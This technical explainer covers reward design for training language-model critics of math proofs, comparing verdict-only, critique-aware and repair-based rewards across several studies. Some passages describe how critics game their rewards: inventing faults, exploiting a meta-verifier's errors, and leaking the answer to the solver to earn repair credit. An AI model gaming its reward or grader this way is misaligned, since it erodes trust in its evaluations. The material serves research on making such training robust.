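Repeated analysis works well for errors that the critic sometimes notices. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 32 independent analyses all miss it is about 3%. But if the critic never recognizes a certain kind of flaw, a proof whose only errors are of that kind receives a label of 1 no matter how many analyses it gets. Training on that label teaches the critic to keep accepting such proofs.

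### A comparison with verdict-only training

Kong and colleagues provide what the DeepSeek experiment lacks, a comparison of verdict-only and critique-aware training from the same starting model. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B with GRPO, using gpt-oss-120b as the meta-verifier. It does not have to judge the proof itself, because it sees the experts' analysis of the proof and only compares the critique with it. It assigns one of four rewards:

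- 1 if the critic rightly accepts the proof, or finds all the relevant errors for the right reasons without adding significant false ones;
- 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few minor false ones;
- 0.5 if it rightly rejects the proof but misses the fatal error or relies heavily on false ones;
- 0 if its verdict is wrong.

The guesser would earn 0.5 on solution A, instead of the 0 it would earn under the DeepSeek product. When no critique in a group finds the real error, this partial credit reinforces invented faults, as a weighted sum does.

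The table shows the results on 94 proofs that Kong and colleagues kept out of training. Each row adds to the one above it, except that critique-aware training replaces verdict-only training. F1 here is the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR.

| Critic | TPR | TNR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Verdict-only training | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Critique-aware training | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
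| More annotations of difficult proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Acceptance only if eight passes agree | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

Critique-aware training raised the true negative rate by 4.8 points over verdict-only training and left the true positive rate almost unchanged. It may help because when all 16 critiques in a group reject an invalid proof, a verdict-only reward scores them the same, while the meta-verifier can still separate good critiques from bad ones.

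The 4.8-point advantage is small for a test of this size. If about half of the 94 proofs are invalid, it amounts to roughly two proofs. Rewarding better critiques may improve verdicts, but the scores cover only the verdicts and don't measure how much more accurate the critiques became.

The later changes to the data had larger effects. Kong and colleagues had experts annotate additional proofs on which repeated verification gave conflicting results, for a total of about 2,000 annotations. Most of these proofs contained errors, so the critic became better at rejecting invalid proofs but accepted only 56.8% of valid ones. To restore the balance, the researchers had the models that wrote the flawed proofs revise them using the experts' suggested corrections. This added about 1,200 valid examples, all repaired proofs that had passed a check by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5.

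Adding the repaired proofs raised TPR by 24.6 points and F1 by 12.7, and lowered TNR by only 2.8. Rewarding critiques instead of verdicts alone raised F1 by 2.6 points. A trainer whose critic rejects too many valid proofs should therefore check the balance of the training data before building a more elaborate reward.

### Requiring every pass to agree

In the last stage, the critic reads each proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if all eight passes do. If the passes were independent, a critic that accepts 81.4% of valid proofs on a single pass would accept only 19% of them all eight times. It actually accepted 79.4%, so it accepts largely the same valid proofs each time. It also repeats many of its mistakes, since all eight passes accepted 15% of the invalid proofs, compared with 23% for a single pass.

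Requiring unanimity had a much larger downside for Moshkov and colleagues, whose system searches for proofs of Olympiad problems. They tested their acceptance rules on 300 mostly difficult proofs, using the scores of three other models as the reference.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 judgments positive | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 positive | 17.0% | 59.4% |
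| At least 12 positive | 25.4% | 30.9% |

This system can tolerate a critic that rejects four out of five correct proofs because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the solver can refine it or submit it later, whereas a wrongly accepted proof can end the search. The same critic would be unusable for grading students' work or for training a solver, since it would rarely reward the solver for a correct proof.

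The 16 judgments came from two differently trained versions of one model, and the second version caught errors that the first missed. Adding eight judgments from a third, more permissive version removed two more proofs, both correct. A trainer using several passes should therefore look for critics that make different mistakes, since running the same critic more often helps less.

### How much verdict scores overstate

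Kong and colleagues also tested eleven existing models as critics on their full set of 888 proofs, scoring each model once on its verdicts and once on its critiques. Under the stricter critique scoring, average TNR fell by 12.3 points and average F1 by 9.0.

Under the stricter score, TNR for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 73.3 to 55.1. This score uses the four levels described above, so a rightly rejected proof still counts half even if the critique misses the fatal error. The average score per rightly rejected proof was therefore 0.75 (55.1 / 73.3). Since each of these proofs scored at least 0.5, at most about half of their critiques can have earned the full score.

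TPR hardly changed, because a critic that accepts a valid proof has no error to explain. So an evaluation with mostly valid proofs would not show much of the problem.

The models also made different mistakes. In an error analysis, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or notation, and it accepted 112 invalid proofs. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the model that Kong and colleagues later trained, wrongly rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Most of the flaws that each model missed were reasoning errors or structural gaps.

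### Evidence from preference judging

Two studies compare verdict-only and critique-aware rewards on larger datasets for preference judging, in which a model reads two responses to a prompt, explains which is better and picks one. These results are less direct evidence for math critics because people can prefer the same response for different good reasons, whereas a claimed error in a proof is either real or not.

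Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human explanations into separate reasons and had a model match them one-to-one with the judge's reasons. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the share of human reasons that the judge recovers. One example asks for short advertisements for a game called Tips. Among other reasons, the human annotator noted that one response left out the game's name and exceeded the character limit. OpenAI's o3 recovered three of the four human reasons. The smaller o3-mini picked the same response but praised its emojis and formatting, and recovered none.

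The training reward was the verdict score multiplied by average precision, which also rewards the judge for listing matching reasons first. At each position *k* that holds a match, one computes the share of the first *k* reasons that match, then adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If only the fourth and fifth match, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16.

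The table shows how rationale consistency changed on a general test set and on creative writing.

| Training | General tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdict × reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Verdict-only training made the judge's explanations worse, although it earned nearly the same verdict reward as training with the combined reward. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% after verdict-only training, and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. This is the best evidence that explanations can deteriorate while verdicts improve, because only the reward differed between the runs.

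The combined reward also improved verdicts, raising the average over two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14B model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30B model. The gains on math were less consistent. On the math part of JudgeBench, the 14B model rose from 78.6% to 91.1%, but the 30B model scored 82.1% with either reward. On the math part of RM-Bench, the 14B model gained 3.1 points and the 30B model lost 0.4.

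When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the judge's reasons, its verdicts no longer agreed with its reasoning. This is the reverse of the problem with the guesser, and it is why a reward for accurate critiques also has to include the verdict.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. The judge earns 1 if it picks the right response and a meta-verifier finds that its explanation captures the main reasons in a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. Spurious correctness is the paper's term for the share of right verdicts whose explanation fails this check. On the HelpSteer3 test set, it was 40.0% for the untrained Qwen3-14B, 46.9% after verdict-only training and 29.2% after R-Align. For the 8B model, the figures were 45.8%, 44.6% and 34.6%, so verdict-only training does not always make explanations worse.

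Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations for both training and testing and also judged whether the trained models' explanations matched them. A lower rate of spurious correctness may therefore partly mean that a judge has learned to reason like Gemini. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro as a judge, its rate of spurious correctness was 5.6%, the lowest in the comparison. The human reasons that Wang, Liu and colleagues used avoid this circularity but cost more to collect.

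Poor explanations may matter even to someone who uses only the verdicts. Lai and colleagues trained a chat model with each of two judges that had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. The model trained with RRM-32B, which had a spurious correctness rate of 59.0% on HelpSteer3, got much worse, while the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. But two judges are too few to show that the explanations caused the difference.

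### Strictness and persuasive mistakes

Kong and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding critiques does not by itself make a critic reject more valid proofs. The true positive rate (the share of valid proofs the critic accepts) fell by about 10 points whether or not they rewarded critiques, and fell further when they added mostly flawed proofs.

Their labels may still encourage strictness. The labels distinguish fatal from recoverable errors, but under the meta-verifier's instructions, a proof counts as correct only if experts recorded neither kind. A critic that accepts a sound proof with one notation slip and lists no errors therefore gets a reward of 0. Anyone who trains a critic with this reward and then treats any listed error as a rejection will reject sound proofs.

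The DeepSeek reward gives an unsure critic a reason to accept. Suppose a proof deserves either 0 or 1. Rejecting it is rewarded only if the proof is wrong and the critic can name a real error, so the threshold for rejecting is the same as with the reward for locating the first error. But any real error counts, so the critic is more likely to name one and has less reason to accept flawed proofs.

A meta-verifier can also make mistakes that the critic learns to exploit. If it accepts one in ten invented faults, the critiques containing them receive the same reward as accurate ones, and training makes similar critiques more common. The meta-verifier's average ratings then rise while the critiques get worse. The meta-verifier's accuracy before the critic is trained is a poor measure of this risk, because the critic's outputs change in response to the reward.

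The meta-verifier used by Kong and colleagues agreed with experts on 96.7% of assessments, but it could compare against the experts' analysis. The DeepSeek meta-verifier has to judge whether a claimed error exists without such a reference. Using a different model for the final evaluation would help only if the two models don't make the same mistakes.

Moshkov and colleagues found such a shared blind spot when official graders marked their system's proofs at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system's verifier and a separate jury of models both estimated about 32 points, but the official score was 30. Both had given too much credit on the same two problems. In an earlier test, one accepted proof received full marks in all 24 judgments by three versions of the model, although it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and an explicit counterexample refuted its result.

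### Valid objections that the reference leaves out

Comparing critiques with an expert's analysis makes the meta-verifier harder to fool, but it penalizes a critic for finding an error the expert missed. Kong and colleagues instruct their meta-verifier to treat the expert's labels as the truth and not to grade the proof again. An objection to a step the expert did not mark therefore counts as false, even if the objection is right. Only steps after the first fatal error are exempt, because the experts did not have to annotate those.

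Suppose an expert overlooks the false claim in step 3 of solution B and marks the solution as correct. The careful critic identifies the error in step 3 and gets a reward of 0, while the critic that only compares answers accepts the solution and gets 1. The expert's mistake has the same effect as a label based on whether the final answer matches. This problem gets worse as critics improve, because more of their unexpected objections will be right.

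The DeepSeek meta-verifier can recognize the objection as valid, but this only partly helps. If the expert graded the solution 1 and the critic gives it 0.5, the critic earns 0.5 for the grade and at most 1 for the critique, so their product is at most 0.5, while accepting the solution without comment still earns 1.

A trainer can look for such cases by running the critic several times on proofs that experts marked as correct. If the critic repeatedly raises the same objection to a proof and a meta-verifier without access to the reference confirms it, an expert should read the proof again. Until then, leaving the proof out of training is safer than penalizing the critic for the objection.

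## Rewarding critiques that help another model repair the solution

A trainer can reward a critique for helping another model repair the solution. That model, the solver, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then writes a revised solution. Software compares the new final answer with the reference answer, and the critic gets a higher reward if they match. This method requires outcome labels but no step labels, expert analyses or meta-verifier.

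### Adding a repair term

As before, *V* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Let *S* be the share of sampled revisions that reach the right answer. The reward is

*r* = *V* + λ*S*,

where λ is now the weight on repair. Suppose a solver revises solution A eight times after each critique. "Step 3 is wrong because 20% of 160 is 32, not 40" leaves it little to work out, so perhaps seven revisions reach 192. The answer-comparer's complaint about step 4 points close to the error and leads to four right revisions. The guesser's invented fault in step 1 leads to only two, in which the solver happens to notice the real mistake. With λ = 1, the three critics earn 1.875, 1.5 and 1.25, so their advantages are +0.33, −0.04 and −0.29.

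The repair term doesn't help with solution B. Its answer is already right, so a critic gets no extra reward for finding the false claim in step 3.

### Critique-RL: why repair alone is not enough

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, first tried to train a critic on repair alone. They used grade-school problems from GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-3B as both the critic and a frozen solver, and compared three rewards:

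- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise;
- the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original;
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious, so the solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but did not correct many more wrong answers. The third made the critic too aggressive, so the solver corrected more wrong answers but still changed right ones to wrong ones. Under each reward, the critic's verdicts became more accurate on either right or wrong solutions and less accurate on the other kind.

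A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that when the critic rejects a solution, the solver repairs a wrong one 20% of the time and spoils a right one 30% of the time, and that nothing changes when the critic accepts. Under the first reward, the critic should reject only if it estimates a more than 60% chance that the solution is wrong. Under the third, the penalty for spoiling a right answer is only 0.2, so the threshold falls to 23%. Both thresholds depend on how the solver responds, so neither reward directly trains the critic to judge correctness.

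Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages of 500 steps each. The first stage rewards only the verdict. The second rewards a correct revision, adds a weighted reward for the verdict, and penalizes the critic for drifting from the first-stage model. They give the verdict's weight as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix. In the example above, a weight of 0.2 would lower the threshold from 60% to 56%, and a weight of 0.9 would lower it to 52%, close to the 50% of a verdict-only reward.

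The table shows results for the 3B model on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. CTRL, a method from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), was developed for code and rewards only repair.

| Critic | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 36.9 | – | 50.0 | – |
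| Fine-tuned only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| Repair reward only (CTRL) | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| First stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both, but no verdict term or drift penalty in the second | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |

Verdict training alone raised verdict accuracy on MATH by 12 points but raised accuracy after revision by less than two points. Training on repair without the verdict term then undid the first stage's gain in verdict accuracy on AQuA. The evidence for the order of the stages is weaker, since the second stage alone came within one point of the full method on MATH.

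Some of these gaps may be noise. In a further run, Xi and colleagues replaced the first repair reward with the second, and accuracy on AQuA after revision fell from 56.7% to 53.9%. But for any one solution, the two rewards differ only by a constant. If the training method compares critiques of the same solution, as GRPO does, the constant cancels and both rewards train the critic identically.

With 7B models, the full method raised accuracy on MATH from 45.7% for the solver's first answers to 58.4% after revision, compared with 53.9% for CTRL. To measure the feedback separately from the verdicts, Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with an answer checker that identified the wrong solutions. The 3B solver then reached 53.3% on MATH with the full method, 50.2% with CTRL and 48.4% with the fine-tuned critic. The full method's critic therefore gave more useful feedback even when its verdicts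 didn't matter.

### RefCritic: a matched test of the repair term

*RefCritic* uses the sum above, but counts the repair term only if the solution is wrong and the critic rejects it. The solver generates eight revisions for each such critique. Because these revisions take a lot of compute, training runs for 600 steps at λ = 0, then 300 at λ = 1.

Fine-tuning on about 10,000 example critiques produced a critic with 80.6% verdict accuracy on AIME 2025 problems, but its feedback raised the solver's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. *RefCritic* takes this as a sign that accurate verdicts can come with superficial critiques. The critic's verdict accuracy was also lower than the roughly 85.6% it would have scored by rejecting every solution.

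The ablation with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is the best available test of a repair reward in mathematics, because two of its runs differ only in λ during the last 300 steps. The table shows the solver's accuracy after revision.

| Critic training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
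| Verdict reward, then verdict plus repair | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The repair term added 1.3 to 2.1 points, but verdict training accounted for most of the improvement over fine-tuning. With a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the final 300 steps raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 but slightly lowered it on the other two sets.

The *RefCritic* ProcessBench scores mentioned earlier are only for the finished critics, so they don't show whether the repair term improved error location or whether verdict training had already done so.

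This reward also makes an unsure critic more likely to reject. If the solver repairs half of the wrong solutions that the critic rejects, a correct rejection earns 1.5 on average, while a correct acceptance earns 1. The critic then maximizes its expected reward by rejecting any solution it considers more than 40% likely to be wrong.

### ReCrit: separating corrections from spoiled answers

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores all four combinations of right and wrong first and second answers. The model earns 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one and −0.1 for staying wrong. However, the paper trains the model that answers the question, not a critic. The feedback comes from fixed templates that challenge the answer, support it or ask for a check, and contain no information about the problem.

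The Qwen3.5-9B model answered questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. Its average accuracy after feedback was 45.4% before training and 45.0% after training with a reward for the final answer alone. A reward that separated the four outcomes raised accuracy to 50.1%, and tuning the outcomes' weights raised it to 51.2%. Further changes raised it to 55.6%, but 2.6 points of that gain came from adding a separately trained model to choose the final answer. Adding this model increased the share of questions where a wrong answer became right from 8.1% to 13.5%, and the share where a right answer became wrong from 1.7% to 4.6%.

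The four-way reward may have less effect on a math critic than in the work of Xu and colleagues, who compare attempts that start from different first answers, some right and some wrong. A critic's trainer usually compares several critiques of the same solution, so only two outcomes are possible within a group. In the original version of GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation then removes the difference between the four-way reward and a plain repair reward. Without the division, the weights on the four outcomes matter. With the repair and spoiling rates used above, a critic should reject a solution only if it estimates more than a 69% chance that the solution is wrong.

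The scientific tasks also limit how far the results apply to mathematics. Many are multiple-choice, so a model that abandons a wrong option has a fair chance of picking the right one, which seldom happens with an open-ended math answer. *ReCrit* gives good reason to report wrong answers corrected and correct answers spoiled separately in mathematics too, but it doesn't estimate how much a math critic would gain.

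### Critiques that pass on the answer

A critic can help the solver repair a solution without checking its steps. Suppose the answer-comparer tells the solver that the coat should cost 192 euros. All eight revisions will probably end in 192, which would earn the critic 2, compared with 1.875 for the careful critic. Training then favors solving the problem and passing on the answer. *RealCritic* (2025) evaluates critiques by the accuracy of the corrected solution, so this shortcut can also raise evaluation scores.

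When Yang, Chen and colleagues tested *DeepCritic*, they told DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to stop at the first error, but it often continued to the end and produced the correct answer. A 7B solver reached 80.0% on MATH500 with its feedback, compared with 77.2% with feedback from their own critic, which was better at locating errors. They reported the DeepSeek result separately because that model often supplied the answer.

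*RefCritic* instructs its critic not to reveal the answer and removes fine-tuning examples that do. Neither its reward nor *Critique-RL*'s penalizes a critique that contains the answer, so leaks could return during reinforcement learning. A trainer could automatically delete the reference answer from each critique before the solver sees it, or give those critiques no reward for a successful repair.

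This only stops the most obvious leaks. A critique like "The increase is 32, so add that to 160" gives away the answer without stating it, and in a short problem it is hardly different from a good correction. A stricter rule would let the critic name the step and explain the mistake but not supply the corrected value. The careful critic could still say that step 3 miscalculates 20% of 160. But the rule would make some legitimate critiques less helpful, especially when the solver can't do the corrected step itself.

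### Repairs without the critique's help

A strong solver may repair its work regardless of the critique. Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o reference solutions and had it assess 600 critiques that preceded successful repairs. It judged 93.3% to be of high quality, but 3.8%, or about 23, had the wrong verdict. In those cases, the solver fixed an error even though the critic had misjudged the solution.

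The obvious control is to have the same solver revise the same solutions without a critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) did this for writing tasks and added two other controls. The table shows how much Qwen3-8B's score rose from 72.3 after one revision.

| Feedback | Gain |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 |
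| Critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| Matching critique | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain therefore required no critique. In mathematics, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compares revision with and without a written self-critique. The critique raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 from 55.6% to 58.0%. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that critiques improved revisions only when researchers selected the most helpful of several. Selecting the best of several direct revisions appeared to work better for a similar amount of computation.

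The controls need problems on which the base model has room to improve. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) trained models on relevant, irrelevant and generic critiques, and all three scored between 85.5% and 85.7% on GSM8K, compared with 85.3% for the base model.

Subtracting the solver's no-critique success rate from the reward has no effect in GRPO, because the rate is the same for every critique of a given solution. The rate is more useful for choosing training data. A trainer can drop solutions that the solver usually repairs without a critique, and those it never repairs even with a good one.

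Using a weaker solver also makes the critique matter more, but a solver can be too weak. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) varied the sizes of the critic and the reviser separately. On logic puzzles, the choice of reviser changed the score by up to 13.4 points and the choice of critic by only 3.9. They also examined 50 cases across five tasks in which a 0.6B reviser had made a solution worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser damaged correct parts of the solution while trying to follow the critique. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that a 32B reviser ignored. A good critique can therefore go unrewarded because the solver is too weak to use it, and a bad critique can be rewarded because a strong solver ignores it. A weak solver also gives the critic more reason to leak the answer, because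 the solver benefits more from being told the result.

Another approach checks whether the repair follows from the critique. Kim and colleagues had a judge model assess the first response, the critique and the revision together, and reward critiques that identified a real weakness the reviser then fixed. A critic trained this way produced a gain of 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for one rewarded only for better revisions. In mathematics, such a judge could withhold credit when a guessing critic marks step 1 as wrong and the solver repairs step 3. But this reintroduces a judge whose mistakes the critic can learn to exploit.

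### Cost, noise and dependence on the solver

Rewarding repairs multiplies the sampling required. *RefCritic* samples eight critiques for each of 128 solutions per training step. If half the solutions are wrong and the critic rejects them every time, the solver must write 4,096 revisions per step, in addition to the 1,024 critiques.

Fewer revisions per critique make the reward noisier. Suppose a good critique leads to a correct revision 60% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time. With one revision each, the poor critique scores higher 12% of the time and the two tie 46% of the time. With eight revisions each, these figures fall to about 7% and 9%. More revisions don't help if the solver consistently fails to use good critiques, and *Feedback Friction* (2025) finds that solvers resist even good feedback, for reasons it could not fully explain. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for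 sarcasm detection, treats feedback that brings no improvement as neutral.

False criticism can also lead a solver to make a correct solution wrong. In *DeepCritic*'s test on MATH500, the 7B solver repaired 4.6% of solutions but turned another 1.4% from right to wrong. *RefCritic*'s repair term doesn't apply to correct solutions, so only the verdict term discourages false alarms. When a solution's answer is right, a trainer could also subtract from the reward the share of revisions that end in a wrong answer.

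A critic may learn what helps one solver. Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each with a different solver, and used their feedback to train Qwen3-8B. Its writing score rose by 3.63 points with the critic trained for it, 2.75 with the one trained for Qwen3-4B and 2.29 with the one trained for Llama-3.2-3B. In mathematics, Xi and colleagues' 7B critic raised its own solver's accuracy on MATH by 12.7 points, but raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracy on the MATH-500 subset by only 1.2 points. The larger solver had less room to improve, so a poor match between critic and solver explains at most part of the difference. The critic's verdicts on the larger model's solutions were still 89.2% accurate.

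A critic can also become less suited to its solver during training if the solver keeps learning. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) argues that a fixed critic becomes outdated as the solver's typical mistakes change, and trains the two together. Kim and colleagues raised the final writing score from 75.96 to 76.72 by alternating between critic and solver training.
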